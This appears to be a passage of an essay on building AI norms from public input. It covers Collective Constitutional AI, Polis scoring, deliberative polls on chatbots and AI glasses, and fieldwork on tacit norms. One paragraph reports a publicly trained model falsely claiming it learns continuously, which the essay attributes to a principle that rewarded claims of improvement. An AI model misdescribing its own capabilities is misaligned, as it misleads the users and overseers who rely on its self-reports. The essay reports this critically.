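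Multiplying the groups' levels of agreement can also favour a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support over one that has a majority in both groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups of 70% and 30% and two statements that each have 60% support overall. If 60% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group agrees but only 43% of the larger one does, the score is 0.43. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest level of agreement in any group, so it would rank the first statement higher (0.60 against 0.43).

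### From statements to a constitution

The researchers had no principled way to decide how many statements to keep. Anthropic's own constitution at the time had 58 principles containing 95 distinct ideas, and they worried that training might fail on a very different document. So they went down the list of public statements from the highest score until they had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model, which produced 75 principles. All the principles counted equally, although some presumably mattered more to people than others.

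Participants agreed with each other a lot, with a median score of 0.70 across all statements. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides", but I am more cautious.

Many of the statements were hard to oppose. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable." Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, as the PRISM participants did with truthfulness. For the man with the scan, the public constitution favours both the response that is "as truthful as possible" and the one that is "least scary", and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

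About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. More of it described what the chatbot should do, while Anthropic's focused on what the chatbot should avoid.

Some of the overlap came from the seed statements. Seven of the 21 were based on Anthropic's constitution, and at least five of those seven reappear in the public one, alone or merged with similar statements. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Participants voted for these rules, so the overlap is evidence that they accepted some of Anthropic's principles, but weaker evidence that they would have proposed them on their own.

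One of the seeds that failed would have stopped the chatbot from acting as if it were giving official medical or legal advice. Anthropic's constitution had a similar principle but the public one has none, although this is probably the rule that matters most to the hospital. Another failed seed was about respect for non-Western perspectives, the subject of four of Anthropic's 58 principles and none of the public's 75. A third would have had the AI put the common good before individual rights, and a fourth would have had it put individual liberty before collective welfare. Anthropic presents these last two as examples of "conflicting public statements", although the researchers wrote both.

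Leaving out a disputed rule doesn't make the chatbot neutral on the dispute. It still has to answer the man, and its answer will depend on its other principles and the rest of its training.

### What the training changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the Anthropic model) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

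The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the blog post that announced the results, calls the difference clear but small. The difference was especially large for disability, which the researchers suggest may be due to the public's emphasis on accessibility. The public constitution also includes a rule against giving information the model isn't confident about, which may have helped on questions where the unbiased answer is "I can't tell".

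Another test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans. The public model's answers were slightly less similar to those of every political group than the other model's were, by 2 to 3 percentage points, even though Americans had voted on its constitution. The researchers attribute this to the public model declining more often to give an opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. If so, the participants wanted a chatbot that stayed neutral on questions where they would take a side themselves, and a developer who matched the model's opinions to theirs would have missed that preference.

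The results on harm are harder to interpret. Raters talked to two models at once and chose between their responses, and the researchers turned the choices into Elo scores, which work much like Bradley–Terry scores. The public model scored 0 and the other scored 22, a difference that was only just statistically significant, though the blog post had reported no significant difference. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, then interpret it as showing that people found Anthropic's version slightly more "helpful". It is therefore unclear which model did better, but the gap was small in any case, since a difference of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time.

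None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues say so, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that how far such models follow a specific principle was still an open question. The closest thing to evidence comes from prompts the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the two models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other said it had no view. The public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, which fits the "least scary" principle.

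A third example shows how a rule can go wrong in training. One public principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning. The other model answered more accurately that its knowledge came from its initial training. The training seems to have rewarded the public model for claiming to improve, although whoever proposed the rule probably wanted it to actually improve.

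The experiment may also have understated what a public constitution can do. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic says was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. Other technical choices had obvious effects. Early versions of both models replied to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness, a choice in which participants had no say.

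### Survey or deliberation?

Anthropic called the exercise "online deliberation", but the participants never spoke to each other. Polis has no reply threads because its designers think such threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic. Participants read instructions and could open a list of frequently asked questions. They had no briefing on the competing arguments and no experts to question, and nobody asked them to vote again after they had thought about it. The exercise can therefore be seen as a survey with an open agenda. Huang and colleagues partly concede this, writing that deliberation between participants "could also yield a more reflective public voice".

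They also argue that wiki-surveys combine two democratic traditions: social choice theory, which studies how to add up people's preferences fairly, and deliberative theory, which holds that people should exchange arguments before deciding. In a wiki-survey everyone's vote counts equally, as in the first tradition, but participants can also raise and consider perspectives that the organisers never thought of. Small and colleagues add that people may move towards agreement when they see on the map what the different groups have in common. They call this a hypothesis and say that no study had yet examined exactly how seeing the map affects people's behaviour. The software's maintainers acknowledge the dispute in the Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology*, where they say it is reasonable to ask whether Polis is for surveying a population or for developing consensus.

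The disagreement is partly about whether reading a stranger's one-sentence opinion can have some of the effect of a conversation. It might, at least for someone who had never considered the family's side of the diagnosis case. But to show that it did, the organisers would need to know what people thought before and after reading the statements. The 2023 experiment didn't measure this, so "survey" is the more accurate word.

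An open agenda is still an advantage. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that deliberative polls collect more reflective opinions, but only on options the organisers set in advance. If the hospital's pollster had asked only whether the chatbot should tell the man or wait for his family, participants in a deliberative poll might never have considered the option of asking him how much he wants to know, whereas a participant in a wiki-survey could have suggested it.

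The two methods can also be used in sequence. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, the Taiwanese project behind the Uber conversation, now does this. A Polis conversation about regulating AI produced five opinion groups. vTaiwan's organisers take the statements that divide such groups to a live event, where participants vote on them, discuss them and vote again.

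### What later projects changed

Some later work tries to fix problems with the Polis software. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that participants typically see fewer than half of the statements. He also found that the groups that Polis reports can't be reproduced from the votes alone, because each round of calculation starts from the results of the previous one. He recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes, as Anthropic's team did. He also cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary produced with a method from social choice theory than by the Polis summary.

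Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of just one. For each other statement, they split the participants into those who approved of it and those who didn't, then measure the scored statement's support on each side. The final score is the average over all these splits. In their experiments, this worked much better than Polis's approach when many votes were missing. It would do less for the families in the diagnosis example, who differ from everyone else on only one or two statements out of hundreds and so would barely affect the average.

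The Collective Intelligence Project has changed how it gathers opinions as well as the scoring. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, reports that it ran six "Global Dialogues" that year with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, using AI to facilitate and translate. The project says that these dialogues, unlike ordinary polls, collect considered judgements after people have been exposed to trade-offs and disagreement. The review doesn't report how much anyone's opinion changed, so the doubt about the 2023 experiment applies here too.

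The organisation has also moved from writing constitutions to writing tests. In one project, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives decided what counts as political bias in a chatbot. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the responses, with over 70% consensus across the political groups. The organisers chose the groups in advance, so no clustering algorithm could overlook one of them. This works only if the organisers already know which divisions matter.

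Tests like these also deal with the biggest gap in the 2023 results. A developer can run 400 prompts and count the failures, but it can't easily check whether a model prefers responses with "the most good qualities". The hospital could likewise ask participants to write criteria for a good reply to the man's scan report, and then check the chatbot's replies against them.

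## Considered judgement: what deliberation changes

Supporters of deliberation want norms to rest on considered judgement, even if that means asking far fewer people. They think a single round of voting, like the one behind Anthropic's public constitution, is not enough.

### What makes a judgement considered

The term "considered judgement" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed testing principles of justice against our considered judgements, meaning the moral judgements we make in conditions that favour clear thinking. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Someone could meet all these conditions without discussing the question with anyone else.

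James Fishkin, a political scientist and director of the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, puts more weight on information and on hearing from other people. He began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polls, and ran the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994 (Colorado Politics, 2026). He thinks most people are rationally ignorant about public questions, because one vote among millions changes almost nothing and studying the issue therefore isn't worth the effort. He told democracy.community that deliberative polling overcomes this because each participant has "one voice in a small group".

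An informed preference is what someone would choose once they know more. A considered judgement requires more than that. Some surveys collect informed preferences by giving people a briefing and arguments on both sides before each question. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* draws on surveys of this kind, the largest of which surveyed 2,509 Americans in February 2026. Suppose a woman reads such a briefing about giving patients bad news, and still answers that she would want the chatbot to tell her. She has an informed preference about her own case. To reach a considered judgement about the norm, she would also have to think about patients unlike her and be able to answer the daughter who wants to break the news herself.

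Group consensus is different again, because it belongs to the group rather than to any one member. *Public deliberation and policy design*, by Stark, Thompson and Marston, explains that citizens' juries and assemblies ask their members to reach it. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A member can vote for a recommendation as a tolerable compromise even if she would have concluded something else herself. And a hundred people can think hard, listen to one another and still disagree about the man and his scan. A deliberative poll would record the disagreement, while an assembly would have to find wording that most members could accept or leave the matter out.

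### Why norms might rest on it

The argument for basing AI norms on deliberation has three premises:

1. A norm should rest on what people would endorse after reflection.
2. Structured deliberation brings people closer to that than a survey does.
3. A sample of people who have deliberated can stand for everyone who hasn't.

If all three are true, the hospital should prefer the answers of 300 people who spent a weekend on the question to those of 3,000 who spent ten minutes on it.

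The hospital case raises a difficulty for the first premise. Rawls set aside the judgements of frightened people, and the man will be frightened when he pastes in his report. A norm that calm people endorse may suit him badly. A company can also abuse the premise by claiming to know what people "would" endorse after reflection and using that claim to overrule what they actually say.

A supporter can answer that the people who make a rule don't have to be in the same state of mind as the people who live under it. Calm people can still think about what a frightened patient needs, particularly if they have just spent an hour with someone who has been one. The abuse is a reason to hold the deliberation instead of guessing its outcome.

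### How a deliberative poll works

Meta has held several deliberative polls with Fishkin's lab under the name "Community Forum". *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023 about how chatbots should behave.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. Of the 5,476 who said yes, the organisers invited 3,974 to the event and put the other 1,502 in a control group that would only answer the questionnaires. 1,545 people took part.

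Participants received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, that set out the arguments for and against each proposal. They then met by video in small groups. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups on this platform typically have 5 to 12 people, and that software queues speakers and gives each one up to 45 seconds. Each group drafted questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered in sessions that alternated with the small-group discussions. Afterwards the participants and the control group filled in the questionnaire again, rating each proposal from 0 to 10.

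The control group is there because people's answers change anyway when someone asks them twice. They may have thought about the question since, or seen something in the news. The effect of the event is therefore the difference between two changes:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose participants' average support for "the chatbot should explain the scan if he asks" rises from 5.0 to 6.5, while the control group's rises from 5.0 to 5.6. The event accounts for only 0.9 points of the participants' 1.5-point rise.

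### Three hundred Americans discuss AI glasses

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for Meta on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees, and published the American results in June 2026. The 319 participants rated three proposals about when the glasses should capture content:

| Proposal | Oppose | Support | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
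| The glasses are always processing and decide for themselves when to capture | 54.7% → 72.7% | 18.2% → 16.0% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| The glasses work out what to capture but ask permission first | 29.4% → 32.9% | 41.3% → 46.0% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| The user controls processing, and the glasses capture only when told to | 8.5% → 3.4% | 72.5% → 85.5% | 10.0% → 1.9% |

Opposition to always-on capture rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about two. Most of the rest of the increase came from people who had started with no opinion or in the middle. Among those who gave an opinion, opposition rose by less, from 63% to 76%. On the second proposal, "don't know" answers fell by over ten points and split almost evenly between support and opposition, so the average rating hardly moved. Many participants may therefore have used the weekend more to form an opinion than to change one.

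The participants gave detailed reasons that a developer would miss by reading only the percentages in the first row of the table. Many objected to always-on capture on behalf of bystanders, whom one participant described as "other people that may not want to be captured". They made an exception for accessibility because they thought a blind wearer who relies on the glasses to read text aloud shouldn't have to grant permission every time.

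They also discussed who should decide how people use the glasses in public. After deliberation, 64.5% opposed having no rules, up from 47.9%, but only 38.9% wanted governments to decide and 23.9% wanted companies to. The most popular option, at 67.9%, was that people should decide for themselves "based on social norms and expectations". Participants therefore favoured relying on norms after deliberating, but the poll did not identify those norms. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* also covers a parallel forum in India, where participants strongly supported user control too but had different preferences about oversight by governments and institutions.

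Participants answered five multiple-choice questions before and after deliberating. The share who could pick out the correct description rose from 51% to 79% for frontier AI (the most advanced models), from 46% to 60% for AI wearables, and from 38% to 55% for "hallucinations" (the false statements that language models produce). Scores improved less on the two questions about how AI works. Correct answers rose from 40% to 47% on how models learn, and from 12% to 13% on what kind of data language models use.

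That last score is lower than guessing would give on an ordinary question with four options, so the question may have been confusing, or many people may have shared the same mistake. Either way, the gap matters because the forum also asked participants to weigh up sharing their data in return for better AI products. Someone who knows nothing about training data can still have a considered judgement about being filmed by a stranger in a café, but it is harder to see how they could have one about contributing to training data.

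The forum had a control group that answered both questionnaires, but the published report compares it with the participants only at the start. The two groups were similar in age, gender, education and where they lived, and their average ratings differed significantly on just two proposals, so comparing their later answers would have been fair. Participants' opposition to always-on capture rose by 18 points, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the rise the event caused. If opposition also rose by six points among the controls, the event accounts for 12 of the 18 points, and if it rose by 18, the event accounts for none.

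The event probably caused the fall in "don't know" answers about the glasses, because being asked twice did little to help people form an opinion in earlier Meta forums. Goyal and colleagues report that in 2023 the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls. In a larger forum in 2022, it fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. There is no equally direct evidence that the event caused the changes in opinion.

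### Did participants change more than the controls?

Chang and colleagues did publish the full comparison of participants with controls for the 2023 forum on chatbots, covering 36 proposals in each country. Participants' ratings changed by significantly more or less than the controls' on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. The weekend had no detectable effect on ratings of most proposals.

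Some of these results may be due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests would produce about two significant results on average even if the event had no effect, so the four American ones are weak evidence by themselves.

A further problem is that the German participants already differed significantly from the controls on 13 of the 36 proposals before any discussion. The organisers chose the control group at random, but only about 39% of invited people across the four countries turned up, whereas 74% of controls completed the second questionnaire. Five of the eight significant German effects were on those 13 proposals, and in all five the participants moved towards the controls' starting position. The largest was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own national organisations, where participants began 0.7 points below the controls and then rose by a full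 point relative to them. Discussion may have softened their views, but a group that scores unusually low partly by chance will also tend to score higher the next time.

The most convincing results are the ones that recurred across countries. In all four, participants moved against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, relative to the controls, and the effect was significant everywhere except Germany. They also moved towards allowing it if users know about it and can see and delete their history, significantly so in three of the four. Four separate samples, each deliberating in its own language, are unlikely to have shifted the same way by chance. This consistency also makes the similar shift towards user control in the glasses forum more believable.

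Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions that didn't change are considered judgements too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable, since someone who talks to the man's daughter and still wants the chatbot to tell him the truth has a better-tested view than before. But it means we can't tell whether deliberation worked from whether opinions changed. We need other evidence, such as what people learned and whether they can give the other side's reasons.

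Two more deliberations took place in the autumn of 2025. The Industry-Wide Forum brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, though they became more open to these with safeguards such as having the user approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to adapt to different cultures. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they wanted agents to do this by asking users directly rather than making inferences from their location or language.

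For the hospital, this would mean asking the man whether his family should hear first, rather than assuming so from his language. (He could infer from being asked that the scan wasn't clear, since nobody asks patients how much they want to know about a clear one.) The two summaries describe what participants thought after deliberating but give no figures from before the event or from a control group, so they aren't evidence of what deliberation changed.

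The other was a poll on Colorado's AI Act, a law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The design is right, but the announcement doesn't give the results, and the Colorado groups are small. If about half of each Colorado group supported a proposal, their final answers would have to differ by around 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with about nine for the national groups.

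The law has also changed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), companies that use these algorithms no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment or adopt a detailed risk management policy. Some of the participants' conclusions about companies' legal responsibilities may therefore concern duties that no longer exist.

An academic experiment gives clearer evidence that deliberation can change opinions about AI. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a deliberative poll with a control group on three government uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and granting parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about the specific cases.

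### Group polarisation

Deliberation can change opinions without improving them. The best-known objection to the second premise is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument, in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. He gave two main reasons for this. Most of the arguments they hear favour the side that most of them already take, and people who want the others to think well of them adjust their position once they see where the group stands.

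Fishkin usually replies that deliberative polls are designed to prevent this. The organisers mix people at random, the briefing gives both sides, the experts disagree with each other, and participants answer the final questionnaire individually, so nobody has to go along with a group verdict.

The reply is strongest when the public is evenly divided, because random mixing can't produce a balanced group from a lopsided population. At the start of the glasses forum, more than half of the participants opposed always-on capture and fewer than a fifth supported it, so a typical group of ten would have had five or six opponents and two supporters.

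The forum's results somewhat resemble the pattern Sunstein described. The average rating changed significantly on 12 of the proposals about capturing content and who should decide. On ten of these, participants moved further in the direction they already leaned. On the other two, both about letting companies decide, they became less opposed. This doesn't prove that group pressure caused the shifts, because good arguments would also have strengthened the majority's view if it was right to begin with. To tell these explanations apart, the lab could check whether small groups that happened to start with more opponents moved further against always-on capture than groups that started evenly split, even though all had the same briefing.

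Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty research papers in which deliberation increased polarisation in roughly half and reduced it in the rest. Their own analysis of Meta's first two forums, in 2022 and 2023, helps to explain the split, because the effect varied by question. Among participants, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 4 of 44 in 2023, and shrank on the rest. Among controls, opinions drew slightly closer together on nearly every question, simply because people answered twice.

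### Who moved, and what moved them

Goyal and colleagues also looked for opinion mixing, their term for when some former opponents of the frank chatbot come to support it more strongly than some former supporters do. This looks more like individuals reconsidering, but averages can't show it. If everyone in a group becomes one point more favourable, the average rises but nobody changes places, which could just mean that the whole group drifted together.

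They measured it with Kendall's τ, a statistic based on every possible pair of participants. For each pair, the researcher notes which of the two was more favourable before the event and whether the order is the same afterwards:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs that swapped)

τ is 1 if no pairs swap and 0 if half of them do. The median τ across the questions was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls in 2023, and 0.248 and 0.296 in 2022. A larger share of pairs swapped among participants than among controls on 93% of the questions in 2023 and 97% in 2022.

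The difference is also small. A τ of 0.385 means that about 31% of pairs swapped order, and a τ of 0.327 means that about 34% did. Deliberation therefore added about three swaps per hundred pairs to the 31 that happened without it. Most of the swapping is the instability that Converse noticed in the 1950s interviews. The additional swaps might come from people reconsidering their views, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, but τ would also fall if people became confused and answered more randomly.

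To find out what changes people's minds, the researchers used transcripts from a 2021 deliberation involving 38 American colleges and universities. The 617 participants met in 116 small groups to discuss subjects such as ranked-choice voting and a wealth tax. A language model rated 6,232 statements on whether each supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified it, and whether it was new to the discussion.

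Groups' opinions moved towards the side that speakers took. When the average statement in a group was halfway between neutral and supportive, the group's opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on the ten-point scale than when the average statement was neutral. The link was stronger where speakers justified their points better, but the novelty of those points made no detectable difference. Participants who stayed silent on a topic showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that speakers were only announcing a change of mind they had already made.

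This seems to support the second premise, because it suggests that people respond to reasons, but the study can't distinguish a sound argument from a vivid one. The model scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A story about a father who learned from a screen at midnight that he was dying would score highly, though it might be either exactly what the group needs to hear or a rare case that crowds out more typical ones. The study also had no control group, and factors missing from the transcripts, such as the personalities in the room, could have affected both what people said and how they voted.

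Groups given the same briefing can reach different conclusions depending on who speaks and how much. A deliberative poll with a hundred groups averages out much of this variation, but a citizens' assembly of forty people meeting once can't. One very persuasive nurse in the hospital's assembly may therefore have a large influence on the result.

### Reflection without discussion

People might avoid these risks by reflecting without discussion, and Rawls also proposed a way to do this. In his thought experiment, people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know what position they will occupy in that society, so they can't favour themselves.

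*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In the game, players harvest trees from their own fields, some dense and some sparse, and an AI assistant can help them. Participants chose a principle for the assistant, either to maximise the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping players with the best fields, or to prioritise the worst off. Only some participants knew which field they would have before they chose.

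Participants behind the veil more often chose to help the worst off, and more often cited fairness, unprompted, as their reason. Attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference, which matters because someone who helps the worst off in case they turn out to be among them is acting out of self-interest. When participants later learned their position and could choose again, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stick with their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them. A considered judgement ought to last in this way, and a questionnaire on the last afternoon of a forum can't show whether it does.

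The veil addresses only one thing that distorts judgement, self-interest. It gives people no new facts or opposing arguments. In the harvesting game this hardly matters, because everyone wants more wood and the only question is how to share the help. But in the hospital case, people disagree about what is good for the man. A woman who doesn't know whether she will be the patient or his daughter may choose more impartially between them, but she still brings her own view of what families owe each other. Rawls's veil also hid people's values from them, which no experimenter can do.

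Still, the exercise is easy to run and works on one person at a time. An organiser could add it to a deliberative poll by asking participants, before they discuss the chatbot, to choose a rule as if they did not know whether they would be the patient, the daughter or the doctor.

### From the sample to everyone else

The third premise is that a sample who have deliberated can represent people who haven't, and its obvious weak point is recruitment. Of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum, a third said they were interested and fewer than a tenth took part. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalise to the public. But this weighting can't correct for differences in people's willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group can't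 reveal this bias either, because its members came from the same interested third. Comparing participants' first answers with those of people who declined the invitation would be more informative.

Even if the sample were perfect, the man's daughter might object to the chatbot's rule. The hospital could tell her that people who began with her opinion changed their minds after two days of discussion, but she could reply that nobody has offered her the same opportunity. The participants' conclusion gives her a reason to consider the arguments that persuaded them, especially if the hospital publishes those arguments, but not to accept the rule if she still disagrees after considering them.

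One response is to let far more people deliberate. In 2004 Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines whether automated moderation could now help spread the benefits of deliberation beyond small samples. If it could, the third premise would matter much less, because fewer people would need others to deliberate for them.

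The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies on the premise more heavily. In September 2026, she argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, that would represent humanity's diversity and could slow the development of dangerous AI. Independence would answer some of the doubts about forums that companies pay for. But an assembly of a thousand people would have about one member for every eight million people on Earth, and many communities with their own customs about illness and death would have no member.

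## Tacit norms: what fieldwork finds and how it becomes a rule

Members of a citizens' assembly, like people who write statements on Polis or explain their rankings to OpenAI, can argue only for rules they can put into words. But when a doctor on a cancer ward gives bad news, the people in the room follow rules that none of them may ever have spelled out, about who sits nearest the doctor, who asks the first question and how long a silence can last. Ethnographers try to find such rules by watching people and then asking them about what happened.

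### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may hold a mistaken theory of it. People recognise a friend at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others. Polanyi recalls that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of him walking about. Such knowledge need not be unconscious. A skier is intensely aware of controlling her body, but she can't state the principles that keep her upright.

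Polanyi's main examples are skills, but Bicchieri argues that a norm also depends on what people expect of one another. According to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she separates empirical expectations, about what others do, from normative expectations, about what others think people ought to do. A daughter may not tell her father what his scan showed because she believes that other families would keep quiet and that her aunts would think badly of her if she spoke. If both beliefs changed, she might tell him. Dönmez and Falenska similarly separate socially enforced norms from moral judgements. The daughter can follow the norm of silence even if she thinks it is wrong.

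A norm can therefore survive even if nobody who follows it likes it. Suppose five relatives would each rather tell the father, but each believes the other four would be appalled, so all five keep quiet. A survey of their private preferences would find that they all support telling him, while an observer in the house would see that nobody does. Both findings would be accurate, but a developer who had only one would misunderstand the family.

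The observer also has to interpret what she sees. In *Thick Description*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One boy's eyelid twitches, a second boy winks at a friend, and a third parodies the wink to amuse his own friends. A thin description records only what a camera would, which is the same movement each time. A thick description of the wink adds that the boy is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, in a code they both know, without the others noticing. On the ward, "the doctor paused and looked at the son" is a thin description. "The doctor gave the son a chance to stop her before she said the word cancer" is a thick one, and it could be wrong because it interprets the pause.

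Habits, secrets and unconsidered opinions can all resemble tacit norms. If a doctor always sits to the left of her desk but nobody would mind if she moved, she has a habit. If the nurses tell relatives first, against hospital policy, and agree not to mention it to managers, they have a secret, which they could explain to someone they trusted. A person who has never thought about chatbots and scans, and makes up an answer for a pollster, has an unconsidered opinion. It doesn't yet affect what the person does, so observation would reveal little, and a chance to learn about the issue and discuss it would be more useful. The best sign of a tacit norm is that when someone breaks it, people wince, make a joke or complain about the offender afterwards, and then struggle to explain what was wrong.

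Circumstances can also be mistaken for norms. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) describes a doctor in California whose patient, a recent immigrant from Mexico, had HIV and kept missing clinic appointments for his HIV-positive son. The doctor asked a medical anthropologist which cultural beliefs were keeping him away. The anthropologist found that the man was a low-paid bus driver who couldn't afford to miss work.

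### A year on a ward

Anthropologists usually spend one to three years in the field, taking part in daily life and keeping meticulous notes (Schmer-Galunder 2026, *Culture in the Code*). An ethnographer studying how families on one hospital ward share a diagnosis would first need permission from the hospital, the staff and the patients. Asking the patients is awkward, because a consent form about "how families disclose cancer" could reveal to a patient the diagnosis his family has been keeping from him. The ethnographer would probably have to describe her subject more broadly, as communication on the ward, and an ethics committee might still keep her out of some rooms.

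For the first few weeks, the staff would behave differently because the ethnographer was there. She would sit in on consultations, wait in the corridor, eat with the nurses and follow the same families from one appointment to the next. She would note what people said and how they moved, and write up her notes the same evening in two columns, one for what happened and one for what she thought it meant. She might write "Doctor asks, 'Who's come with you today?' Son answers. Father looks out of the window" in the first column, and in the second her guess that the father has left the conversation to his son.

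In interviews she would ask about particular incidents, because a doctor asked for his rule about telling patients would probably recite the hospital's policy. She might ask instead, "On Tuesday you found out who had come with him before you opened the file. What would you have done if he had come alone?" The doctor would then have something specific to remember, and his answer might surprise them both. Finally, she would take her account back to the people in it and look for cases that didn't fit. Their objections would be useful but not decisive, since a senior doctor might reject an accurate account that made the ward look secretive.

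Geertz acknowledges how much of this is interpretation. He describes an anthropologist's data as "our own constructions of other people's constructions". An ethnographer also sees mainly what her informants, the people who explain the setting to her, help her understand. He doesn't trust an account just because it is coherent, since few things are as coherent as a swindler's story. He also concedes that interpretive work tends to escape systematic assessment, so readers either see the point or don't. This is a serious weakness compared with a survey, where another pollster can put the same questions to a new sample. Nobody can repeat a year on a ward, so readers have to rely on the ethnographer to record enough detail for them to dispute her reading.

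### A photocopier and a migraine clinic

Two studies of earlier computer systems suggest that the trouble can be worthwhile. In the early 1980s, Xerox's customers complained that one of its photocopiers was too complicated, and its researchers built a computerised help system to guide people through each job. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company, filmed pairs of first-time users trying to work the machine and analysed the films in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Because they worked in pairs, the users talked to each other about what they thought was happening. Suchman set out each session in columns that separated what the users said and did from the small part of it that the machine could detect, such as a button press.

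Some of the trouble came from a rule of conversation. When someone repeats a request you have just carried out, you usually conclude that you did it wrong. But the copier repeated instructions because some jobs require the same steps for every page, so users could take the repetition as a sign of failure and look for a mistake they hadn't made. Hardly anyone would mention such a rule in an interview about photocopiers. The customers had said that the machine was complicated, which was true but didn't tell the designers what to change.

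The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in AI laboratories in the 1980s. She studied the people who built expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. The builders typically interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into if–then rules. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), Forsythe argued that they treated expertise as whatever an expert could state and left out the rest.

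She later worked with a team designing software to explain migraine to patients. The team's fieldworkers sat in on neurology consultations and talked at length with people who had migraine. Some patients feared that they had something fatal, such as a brain tumour, but hadn't told their doctors. A designer who interviewed only the neurologists could easily have missed this. Both interviews and observation contributed to the discovery, so the case is stronger evidence for fieldwork as a whole than for observation alone.

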